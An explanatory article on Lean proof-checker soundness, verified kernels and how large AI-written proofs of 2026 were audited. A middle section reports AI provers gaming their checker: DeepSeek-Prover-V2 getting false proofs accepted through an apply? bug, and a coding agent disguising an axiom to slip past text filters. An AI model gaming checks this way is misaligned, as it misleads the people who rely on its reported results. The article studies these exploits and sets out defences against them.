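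Isabelle constructs recursive data types in a similar way. For recursive functions, it starts from a relation in which no chain of smaller and smaller inputs can go on forever, then proves that the required function exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but it only has to be done once. The code for these constructions is outside the kernel, so a bug in it may cause a construction to fail but can't introduce a contradiction.

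Lean's developers build inductive types into the kernel because the kernel compares expressions by computing them, and the rules for inductive types are part of that computation. If the developers derived these types from simpler ones, some of these rules would become theorems that proofs would have to cite. Paulson says he isn't sure why theories like Lean's can't derive recursion from something more basic, but he suspects a technical reason.

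A tool by Breitner shows that much of what Lean's kernel takes as built in could be proved instead. It can construct any Lean inductive type from five basic ones, such as the natural numbers and a type for pairs, and it proves the constructed type's rules as theorems. Breitner wrote it to help people build verified checkers. Arthur Adjedj is also working on simplifying the official kernel and on smaller kernels, so Lean's developers seem to accept part of Paulson's complaint.

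#### Whether stored proofs are worth their cost

Paulson also objects to storing proof terms, which use a lot of memory. He sees them as a backup that fails when the kernel does. He also blames storing them for the kernel's failure, because only systems that store proofs seem to need everything in the kernel. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

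The Collatz case is weaker support for Paulson's doubt than it looks, because the backup checker failed only in a version for which a fix already existed. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the newly found bugs. These came from a deliberate search, so there is still no example of nanoda catching a false proof that someone had presented as real. But nanoda would have rejected proofs that used those bugs, which is the protection Paulson doubted.

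Storing proofs doesn't require a large kernel. Metamath stores every step of its proofs, yet its checker does little more than substitute expressions into earlier statements and compare the results. The Collatz bug is a good reason to use a smaller kernel, but only a weak reason not to store proofs.

Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, a related system, for people who care most about soundness. He calls Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof of correctness, "the ultimate" choice. Kumar is one of Candle's developers.

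#### Whether to restrict metaprogramming

Other people in the discussion wanted to remove or restrict metaprogramming, since the Collatz exploit depended on it. De Moura argues that this is misguided because the elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness can't depend on it to block bad terms. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself, wherever they come from.

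He sees this separation as one of the main advantages of proof terms, since a kernel can check them in a separate process from the code that produced them. That is a good answer to the proposal about metaprogramming, but it doesn't answer Paulson's complaint about how much the kernel does, because the Collatz exploit also worked on a kernel that ran by itself.

### Checkers with a correctness proof

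Testing and bug hunts can't show that a checker has no bugs left. A verified checker comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This proof covers every input, including those nobody has thought to test.

When the Collatz bug became public, the main project of this kind was lean4lean, which Carneiro had been working to verify for years. His consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that Carneiro would have noticed the check was missing when he reached that part, because the proof would have failed there.

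#### Proving every step

Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, didn't want to wait. On July 30, he began working with Claude on a different kind of checker, which would prove each of its steps as it ran. It interpreted every Lean type as a set and every term as a member of a set. If it determined that a term had the type of natural numbers, it also had to prove, in a small separate system, that the term's interpretation belonged to the set of natural numbers.

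After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Suppose a proof applies the function f(x) = x + 1 to 4. An ordinary checker replaces this with 4 + 1 and continues. Breitner's program first had to prove that the expression was a function on sets and that 4 was a permitted input. He calls this extra work the "certification tax". He abandoned the program but kept the part that constructed inductive types from simpler ones, and he announced that part as a separate tool on August 17.

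#### What con-leche's proof says

His next checker, con-leche, doesn't have that overhead, because its correctness proof covers all its steps in advance. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each term of that type to a member of the set.

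This rules out a proof of `False` in a few steps:

1. `False` has no constructors, so the corresponding set is empty.
2. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the proof would correspond to a member of that set.
3. An empty set has no members, so con-leche can't accept such a proof.

If con-leche had lacked a check like the one missing in the Collatz case, it would have accepted definitions that have no model, and the theorem would have been impossible to prove. The theorem also addresses the more basic worry that Lean's logic could be inconsistent even if a kernel applied it perfectly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) cites the theorem for this purpose.

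The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. A program that rejected every proof would also never accept a false one. According to Sutherland, an older version of con-leche gave no verdict on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it didn't support one of the inductive types in the proof. Users who get this result should treat the proof as unchecked and try another checker.

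#### What the proof assumes

A theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof therefore needs an assumption, which is that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

That set theory is stronger than ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics. Lean has an endless hierarchy of types that contain other types, and logicians interpret it by adding inaccessible cardinals to ZFC. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

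Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when the extended set theory can. This large class of statements includes Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture. A mathematician who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no additional reason to distrust Lean's logic on these questions. Someone who accepts only ZFC might have one, although few mathematicians regard inaccessible cardinals as a serious risk.

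Trusting con-leche's consistency proof is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Checking the proof with other kernels reduces this risk. As with any formal statement, someone also has to read the consistency theorem and confirm that it describes the program people actually run.

#### Why con-ron is written in Rust

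Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. That version could behave differently if there is a mistake in Lean's compiler or in its runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic with very large numbers.

The risk is real. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data compression program verified in Lean. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, meaning that it could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The contradiction that Trail of Bits derived through native evaluation also came from compiled code that did not match its definition.

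Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, doesn't depend on Lean's compiler or runtime when it checks a proof. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof, but de Moura thinks Rust's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same bug.

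Con-ron is much less useful against an error in the consistency proof, since con-leche and con-ron both rely on that proof. Bailey wrote nanoda separately, so it may catch an error that the two share, even though it has no correctness proof.

| Checker | Language | Design | Correctness proof by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel | C++ | The reference for other kernels | No |
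| nanoda | Rust | Written independently | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Designed along with its proof | Yes |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | Yes, through con-leche |

Lean4lean's close resemblance to the official kernel was a weakness in the Collatz case, but it also means that a finished verification of lean4lean would be good evidence that the official design is sound. The official kernel's C++ code could still contain its own mistakes. In October, de Moura expected the proof within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory behind it, but nobody had published the result.

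#### Speed

The verified checker con-leche is also fast. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and it can divide the work among many processor threads. On the Riemann hypothesis proof, con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes with 80.

### Rechecking a project with lake check

Lean 4.35.0, released by mid-October 2026, has a command, `lake check`, that makes these checkers easier to use. It exports a project's declarations and rechecks them with `leanchecker`, which runs the official kernel without the rest of Lean. Both steps run in a sandbox, which users can turn off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

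With the `--paranoid` option, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel with stricter memory management. This version stops with an error if something corrupts its memory, which could otherwise lead to a wrong verdict that nobody notices. De Moura asks users to tell the developers if the kernels disagree about a proof.

Confirming that a project proves the requested theorem still requires Comparator and a challenge file. The Lean Language Reference describes Comparator combined with external checkers as the "gold standard".

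Very large projects are a problem for every external checker. One Lean project, on a theorem named after Courtade and Kumar, already has more than 50 million lines. The current method exports a whole project as text and checks it from the beginning. Lean's developers are working on a more compact file format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. They also want users to be able to plug in other kernels. By December, the Kernel Arena had 36 checkers.

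### A bet on whether a false proof will survive review

Two specialists have publicly bet $256 for charity on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof will fool experts within a year. One works on cybersecurity and formal methods, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. For the cybersecurity specialist to win, the proof must pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss it, for example because it claims to settle a significant question, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

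The security specialist expects this to happen because AI systems are getting better at finding bugs and because training can reward them for cheating. An AI can also produce a hundred million lines of code, and a trick would be hard to find in that much code.

The metaprogrammer expects more soundness bugs too, and more cheating by AI, but thinks experts will notice them quickly. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing has to use a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for even in a huge file. Exploits also tend to fail when someone checks them in a different way. For example, if a reviewer writes out the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator rejects it. Since Comparator works from an exported data file, investigators can also examine a suspicious proof without running its author's code.

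The Collatz case supports the metaprogrammer to some extent. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and Gopinathan's report, longer than the bet's 48 hours. But people who reviewed the project, and Claude when asked to review it, could tell that the proof was a cheat. The project was small enough to review, and nobody has yet tested how quickly experts would find a similar definition in a project of several million lines.

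Verified kernels make it less likely that such a proof will succeed through a kernel bug. However, the bet also covers a proof whose formal statement is subtly wrong, and no kernel can detect that error.

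## Do AI systems learn to exploit a faulty checker?

Many AI provers are trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes proofs, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. If the checker accepts a faulty proof, training reinforces that proof too. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the model can learn to exploit the checker without intending to deceive anyone.

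The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that in each round of training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof earned 1 if it passed verification and 0 if it didn't, and training favoured proofs that scored higher than others of the same theorem.

This comparison gives rare successes a large influence. The usual method subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each passing proof scores 1. If only one passes, it scores about 5.6. So a single false acceptance on a theorem the model can't prove affects training more than any one of 16 valid proofs of an easier theorem.

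### How many acceptances are false

Suppose a fraction p of all attempts are valid proofs, and the checker accepts these plus a further fraction e that are invalid. Invalid proofs then make up e/(p + e) of what it accepts. The table shows this share for e = 0.1%.

| Valid proofs (p) | False share of acceptances |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0 (unprovable statement) | 100% |

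The same checker can therefore be adequate for easy theorems and almost useless for hard ones. If it wrongly accepts 0.1% of attempts to prove an unprovable statement, the chance that it accepts at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has used a trick once is likely to use it again.

Training tends to use hard problems, since a model learns little from theorems it always proves. DeepSeek chose challenging problems that an earlier stage of the model could still solve. Training can also increase how often the model gets a false proof past the checker. If that rate rises from 0.1% to 1% of attempts while correct proofs stay at 2%, the false share of accepted proofs grows from 5% to 33%.

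### The bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used

DeepSeek released its prover on April 30, 2025, in two sizes. The large model, with 671 billion parameters, apparently solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition. The small one, with 7 billion, appeared to solve 13 that the large one missed. DeepSeek's researchers called this unexpected and discussed it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used Mathlib's functions for cardinals (the sizes of finite and infinite sets), while the large model didn't.

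The small model's higher score was a warning sign. When the models wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, the small one solved 23 Putnam problems and the large one solved 16, with 1,024 attempts per problem.

People found the cause in a forum discussion that Jiang (2025) started, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the small model's proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing difficult. One was supposed to show that if an n × n matrix has orthogonal rows and every entry is 1 or −1, any a × b block of ones must satisfy ab ≤ n. The model's proof never used the orthogonality. It rewrote both sides of the inequality as cardinals and left the inequality to `apply?`.

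`apply?` found no proof and left a hidden placeholder. Lean would normally have given a warning, but the cardinals introduced a separate error in the proof's types. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the combination made Lean drop the theorem without reporting either problem. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the earlier system used Lean's messages to check proofs and that the new one probably did too. A checker that relied on those messages would have accepted the proof.

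*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) counted at least three faulty solutions: the two Putnam proofs and one from miniF2F. The miniF2F theorem correctly states that if n nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. But the model's proof relied on a false intermediate claim with the exponent 1/m, which Lean rounds down to 0 when m is above 1. The claim then means that any m nonnegative numbers have an average of at least 1. This is false when they are all 0, so the model could not have validly proved the claim.

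The bug had little effect on DeepSeek's main results. Only one of its 439 published miniF2F solutions used `apply?`, and it wasn't in the half of the benchmark used for the headline score. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the large model's solutions to the 49 Putnam problems, and all passed. He then lowered the count to 47 because two of the formal statements had errors that made them much too easy, a problem that stricter proof checking could not have found.

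By August 2025, DeepSeek had revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug for several Putnam problems. DeepSeek wrote that this behaviour was absent from the large model's proofs. But SafeVerify's developer noticed that the faulty miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published solutions, and that the large model's score in that category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This suggests that the large model had used the bug at least once.

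#### Whether training taught the trick

Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous prover's output, although DeepSeek tested both provers in the same Lean environment. Thomas Zhu, who investigated the bug, first thought the combination with cardinals was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the small model used cardinals in problems that didn't require them.

In Jiang's thread, Rute asked why the model didn't use the trick more often if it had learned one that could solve anything. Leni Aniva replied that training probably hadn't gone on long enough for the trick to become common. That is plausible, but DeepSeek has not published the training records that would show whether its use was increasing. A better test would be to train the same model again with a corrected checker and compare the two versions.

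### Hidden placeholders in the Reward-Oracle study

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang published an audit of every proof that compiled in their experiments with three provers and four benchmarks. They found hidden placeholders only in the small DeepSeek model's proofs on PutnamBench. The table shows the results for 32 attempts per problem alongside the results for 128 given earlier.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the audit | False |
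| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Without search, quadrupling the number of attempts added one real solution and four false ones. This fits the formula, since the model solves the easier problems early and spends most of the extra attempts on problems where p is very small. The false solutions also exaggerated the benefit of search. With 128 attempts, search seemed to solve 26 more problems than writing complete proofs, but the real difference was 15.

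Vamshi and Yang did not train the model, so the behavior they observed was already there. Their search uses the checker's verdicts to decide which plans to pursue, so a wrongful acceptance makes a plan look promising. They don't blame the search for the false proofs, but they think it could give a model that already behaves this way more opportunities to do so.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. The same model solved less than 17% of LeanPhysBench, a set of physics problems, and none of its accepted proofs contained a hidden placeholder. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it didn't know enough about formal physics to write the code that the trick requires. The error rate e can therefore vary with the subject and the model, even when the checker stays the same.

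The audit could not find tricks that the axiom report itself misses, such as Limperg's unchecked theorem.

### A disguised axiom in FormalQualBench

A coding agent can run builds and write metaprograms, so it has more ways to influence a verdict than a model that only writes a proof. The FormalQualBench agent mentioned earlier, for example, hid an axiom from text filters in a proof it submitted in May 2026, and Comparator caught the axiom.

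The weakness was in the filters, not in Lean. A disguised axiom is less likely to be an accident than a failed `apply?`, because the disguise has no mathematical purpose. But one submission isn't enough to tell how often coding models do this, or whether training had rewarded it.

### Breitner's observation

In December 2026, Breitner described as theoretical the worry that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean's kernel because that was easier than proving the theorem. He wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

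The FormalQualBench case doesn't contradict him, because the agent got past a text filter and did not use a bug in Lean. The DeepSeek case is closer to a counterexample, since the model used a real Lean bug and there is no sign that anyone had asked it to. However, the bug was outside the kernel, and the model was a prover, not an agent that explored Lean's code. Nobody has shown that the model was trying to exploit anything. Kumar's Collatz "disproof" used a kernel bug, but a person published it, so it is weak evidence about what an agent would do on its own.

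Breitner's experience is therefore good evidence that agents rarely attack the kernel deliberately in work that Lean's developers see. It is much weaker evidence about training, where a company may generate millions of proofs that no outsider reads. It also doesn't rule out accidental exploits, which make a proof just as worthless as deliberate ones do.

### Strict checking during training

The most direct defence is to lower e before training starts. In Rute's thread, SafeVerify's developer advised companies to use the safest available checker during training, because correcting a model is harder after using most of the computing budget. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the strictest possible verification for rewards.

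If a stricter checker reduces e from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong falls from 91% to 1% at p = 0.01%. The chance of at least one wrongful acceptance in 1,000 attempts on an unprovable statement falls from 63% to 0.1%. That chance is 63% again with a million attempts, so a training run that makes more attempts needs a better checker.

In 2025, Rute proposed a faster approach that uses a fast checker for training, occasional strict checks to find its faults, and strict checks for all published results. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* follows the last part of this plan by accepting only solutions that pass Comparator. But checks on published results come too late to stop training from reinforcing a trick that fools the fast checker.

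Checking every rewarded proof strictly may be practical. One of DeepSeek's training rounds produced 256 × 32 = 8,192 proofs. At the average speeds Xin and colleagues measured, Comparator would take about 14 days to check them all one after another. If the faster `verify_proof` screened them first and accepted 2%, Comparator would need to check only those 164, because rejected proofs earn no reward. Both steps together would take about 28 hours, and a company could divide that work among many machines.

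The strict checker also has to detect a missing theorem, as happened with the `apply?` bug in Lean 4.9.0. In 4.15.0, the theorem was present but depended on `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this bug among the problems that Comparator doesn't solve. That seems too pessimistic, because Comparator would reject a solution without the required theorem, as SafeVerify did with DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof.

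Old Lean versions are another risk, because benchmarks often fix the version to keep scores comparable, which also preserves its bugs. *AutoformBench*, from November 2026, uses Lean 4.32.2, which includes the fix for the Collatz bug but predates the August release that fixed several other kernel faults. Adding nanoda as a second kernel would help, since it caught the faults found in that summer's search.

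### False statements planted as tests

SafeVerify's developer, who uses the forum name GasStationManager, argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that trainers should expect their checkers to have bugs. The developer proposed planting statements known to be false among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a fault.

Rute doubted that bugs were inevitable, because the code that people have to trust can be small and experts can inspect it. The kernel bugs of 2026 support GasStationManager's view, although the verified kernels that followed are the kind of improvement Rute wanted. Planted statements are still useful with a verified kernel, because the surrounding software can have faults.

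The planted statements have to be plausible. Rute pointed out that a language model may not seriously try to prove something obviously false, so a test with 1 = 2 might never trigger the behaviour it was meant to find. Faulty benchmark problems would be better, since they look like ordinary exercises. The trainer should have a kernel-checked disproof of each one, because otherwise an accepted proof might only mean the statement was true.

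Passing such a test is weak evidence unless the test is very large. If the checker rejects 1,000 independent attempts on false statements, its error rate e could still be as high as 0.3%, because a checker with that rate would reject all 1,000 about 5% of the time. On problems where p = 0.01%, e must be below about 0.0005% for at most 5% of acceptances to be false. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 570,000 attempts without a wrongful acceptance.

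Ammanamanchi and colleagues in effect ran a small test of this when they gave two provers 20 unprovable benchmark statements. Neither prover appeared to solve any of them, even though one was the small DeepSeek model, which is known to use the `apply?` bug. The reason may have been a better checker, too few attempts or unsuitable problems. A clean result on these 20 statements therefore did not mean that the model never exploits checker bugs.

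#### Pairing a statement with its negation

GasStationManager also suggested giving the model both a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts proofs of both, it must be faulty, because they can't both be true. The trainer doesn't need to know which one is false, so this also works for open problems.

The test detects a fault only if the checker accepts proofs of both the true statement and the false one. Suppose that p = 0.01% and e = 0.1% for a hard problem, and that the model makes 1,000 independent attempts at each statement. The checker then has a 67% chance of accepting at least one proof of the true statement and a 63% chance of accepting at least one proof of the false statement, but only a 42% chance of doing both. Testing a single planted false statement would reveal the fault 63% of the time with half as many attempts, but somebody would have to know in advance that the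 statement was false.

The trainer also has to form the negation correctly. The negation of "every x that meets the conditions has property C" is "some x that meets the conditions lacks C". A common mistake would be to write "every x that meets the conditions lacks C" instead. If no x meets the conditions, both "every" statements are true, and a perfect checker will accept proofs of both. The trainer would then have found a misformalization like the one in CombiBench, not a fault in the checker.

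#### Exploits that the tests miss

GasStationManager worried that if trainers discard every model that fails these tests, the remaining models might be those whose exploits avoid the traps. GasStationManager wasn't sure whether this was realistic, and there is no published experiment on it.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 trained models use an exploit. Fifteen use it on any statement, while five use it only on statements that are probably true. A test with false statements catches the 15, and discarding them reduces the share of exploiting models from 20% to about 6%. But the remaining five pass the test, so repeating it won't detect them.

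This concern applies to DeepSeek's three known cases because all three theorems are true. A planted false statement would have exposed the `apply?` bug only if the model had used the same trick on that statement.

A better response to a failed test is to repair the checker and then retrain from a version of the model that predates the exploit. If all 20 models use the same bug, repairing it also removes the reward for the five selective ones. Trainers could also keep some test statements out of training so that a model can't adapt to them.

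#### Asking another model to read the proof

A second language model can look for suspicious steps in proofs of true theorems. Planted false statements can't test such proofs directly. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. Zhu found that o3 also reported errors that weren't there and that Opus 4 missed real ones.

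Both models then rejected a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 positive whole numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. SafeVerify had accepted that proof, but the models couldn't follow its chained tactics. Current models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would do now. But if a reviewer like this decided the rewards, the prover could exploit its mistakes too. It is safer to use its objections to choose which accepted proofs people should examine.

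## How were the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 checked?

People who want to rely on a proof of 13 million lines have to choose the right checks and find a computer large enough to run them. In November 2026, Buzzard listed four questions on the Xena blog to ask about any Lean project, especially one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
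3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Somebody has to read the statement to decide what it means, and a build shows whether the code compiles. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends Comparator and its `--paranoid` option for the other two questions.

Even small projects can fail this test. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied the four questions to its own 26 AI-written Lean files, none of which imported a library. Two of the files had stopped compiling under the newest Lean release. Six kernels accepted every file in its final form, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, which no kernel could have detected.

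### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the proof between August 7 and 17, 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean. The final result uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems the agents proved, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

#### How Prove2Me accepted each result

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's research group at Columbia University. Each theorem has a card with its formal statement. A card's proof can cite other cards, called its children, before anyone has proved them. The platform compiles each proof separately and gives Lean only the children's statements, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. This keeps each check small and lets many agents work at once. A card counts as proved once its own proof has passed and all its children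 have proofs.

Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only reasoned about. The kernel would have rejected any proof of that lemma, so the review prevented wasted effort but didn't affect whether the final proof was valid.

Checking cards one at a time can miss circular citations. If one card proves P by citing Q and another proves Q by citing P, both compile, but together they establish neither. So when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, an agent told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

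The planned recheck covered this case. It had to confirm that every proof matched its card and used only the standard axioms and its declared children, and that no dependencies were circular. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. The project also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so readers don't have to trust a definition that the agents wrote.

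Anthropic then ran Comparator with a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and nanoda both accepted the proof, but Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster. Anthropic published the changes and says they don't affect the typing rules. Anyone who doubts this would have to check the changes or repeat the run with an unmodified copy.

#### Buzzard's check

Buzzard tried to compile the proof on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the build took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's, and Comparator accepted the result. Because Anthropic provided the hardware, the check was less independent than one on Buzzard's own machine would have been, but the code is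 public, so others can repeat the check elsewhere.

Buzzard noticed that one important part of the argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Files that Anthropic adapted from an earlier project cover the smaller odd primes. That project had formalized the theorem for the odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Comparator's result confirms that the final theorem covers every exponent above 2.

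Buzzard also looked for signs that the AI had exploited a kernel bug. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, and Buzzard saw that they defined a convenience tactic. The search was sensible because the Collatz exploit had needed a metaprogram, but it relied on the agent to find every suspicious line. The nanoda run is better evidence because it checked every declaration.

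After the August run, the team also moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, the version that fixed the kernel bugs found that summer. The move changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. Keeping a proof of this size compatible with a current kernel can therefore take a lot of work.

### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files (called modules in Lean). There was no paper to compare the Lean code with, so the formal statement was especially important. It is a short Mathlib definition, `RiemannHypothesis`. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s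 has real part 1/2.

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The points where it equals zero, its zeros, determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows its expected value. This table lists the parts of Mathlib's definition in order:

| Part of the statement | Meaning | Effect of leaving it out |
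| --- | --- | --- |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s | Lean wouldn't know what `s` was |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | False, because the claim would cover almost every complex number |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s isn't −2, −4, −6 or any later even number in this sequence | False, because these "trivial" zeros don't have real part 1/2 |
| `s ≠ 1` | s isn't 1 | None |
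| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is 1/2 | No conclusion to prove |

The `n + 1` is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n = 0 gives the first trivial zero, −2. The `1 / 2` doesn't round down to zero because `s.re` is a real number.

The condition `s ≠ 1` follows ordinary mathematics, where the zeta function is undefined at 1. Mathlib has to assign a value there and uses (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This value is about −0.98, so 1 isn't a zero in Mathlib and the condition doesn't exclude any zeros.

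An earlier project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), added the zeta function and the formal statement to Mathlib, so Alpöge didn't write this definition and nobody could have adjusted it or the statement to suit this proof.

The release proves four more theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in arithmetic progressions. The statements about these functions came with the proof, so they needed a closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines their clauses and explains why two of them need a strict inequality.

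The general statement covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. One of the L-functions is (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), which is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. These zeros occur about every 9.06 units along the line with real part 0, so the statement would have been false if it had included that line.

### Sutherland's audit

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof the day it was released. By 22:05 UTC, his audit had produced the results in this table. The export of the whole proof is 61.6 GB.

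| Check | Result | What a pass rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing files and proofs that Lean rejects |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | Reliance on `sorry`, custom axioms or native evaluation |
| Look for axioms declared outside Lean's core | None | A custom axiom that the axiom report missed |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from its dependencies with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | An altered definition, such as a fake zeta function |
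| Replay every module with `leanchecker` | All accepted | A theorem stored without a kernel check |
| Compare the exported challenge with another project's copy | Same hash | A mistake or change in Sutherland's copy of the challenge |
| Run nanoda on the export | Accepted | A false proof that depends on a bug only in Lean's kernel |
| Run Lean's default and paranoid kernels on the export | Still running | An error that appears only when the kernel checks the export |
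| Run Comparator from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed; kernels still running | Changed statements, extra axioms and invalid proofs |
| Run con-leche on the export | Accepted | A false proof that depends on a programming error in an unverified kernel |
| Match the five theorems to the challenge with con-leche | All matched | A changed statement, even if Comparator had a bug |
| Run lean4lean on every module | All passed, five after a rerun | A false proof that depends on a bug lean4lean doesn't share |
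| Run the copies of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean 4.36 | Declined | Nothing |
| Run the copy of lean4lean included with Lean 4.36 | Couldn't read the library | Nothing |

Some of these checks protect against problems that had already occurred in 2026. The Riemann proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the native evaluation fault that Trail of Bits had used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, but the axiom report showed that the proof didn't use native evaluation. Comparing the Mathlib files mattered because people had read the definition of the zeta function in the official library, and their reading applied to this proof only if it used the same definition.

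Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, so a version of the AI that had helped write the proof also helped check it. But the verdicts came from separate programs, and Sutherland published the logs, files and hashes from the checks so that others could repeat them.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking the proof with Claude Code at the University of Waterloo. Starting from Alpöge's original files, he compiled all the modules, listed the axioms, replayed every module and ran nanoda. All four checks had passed by November 21. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities adds that dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same export.

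### Checks that gave no verdict

None of the checkers in Sutherland's audit found an invalid step, but several stopped or were slow for other reasons.

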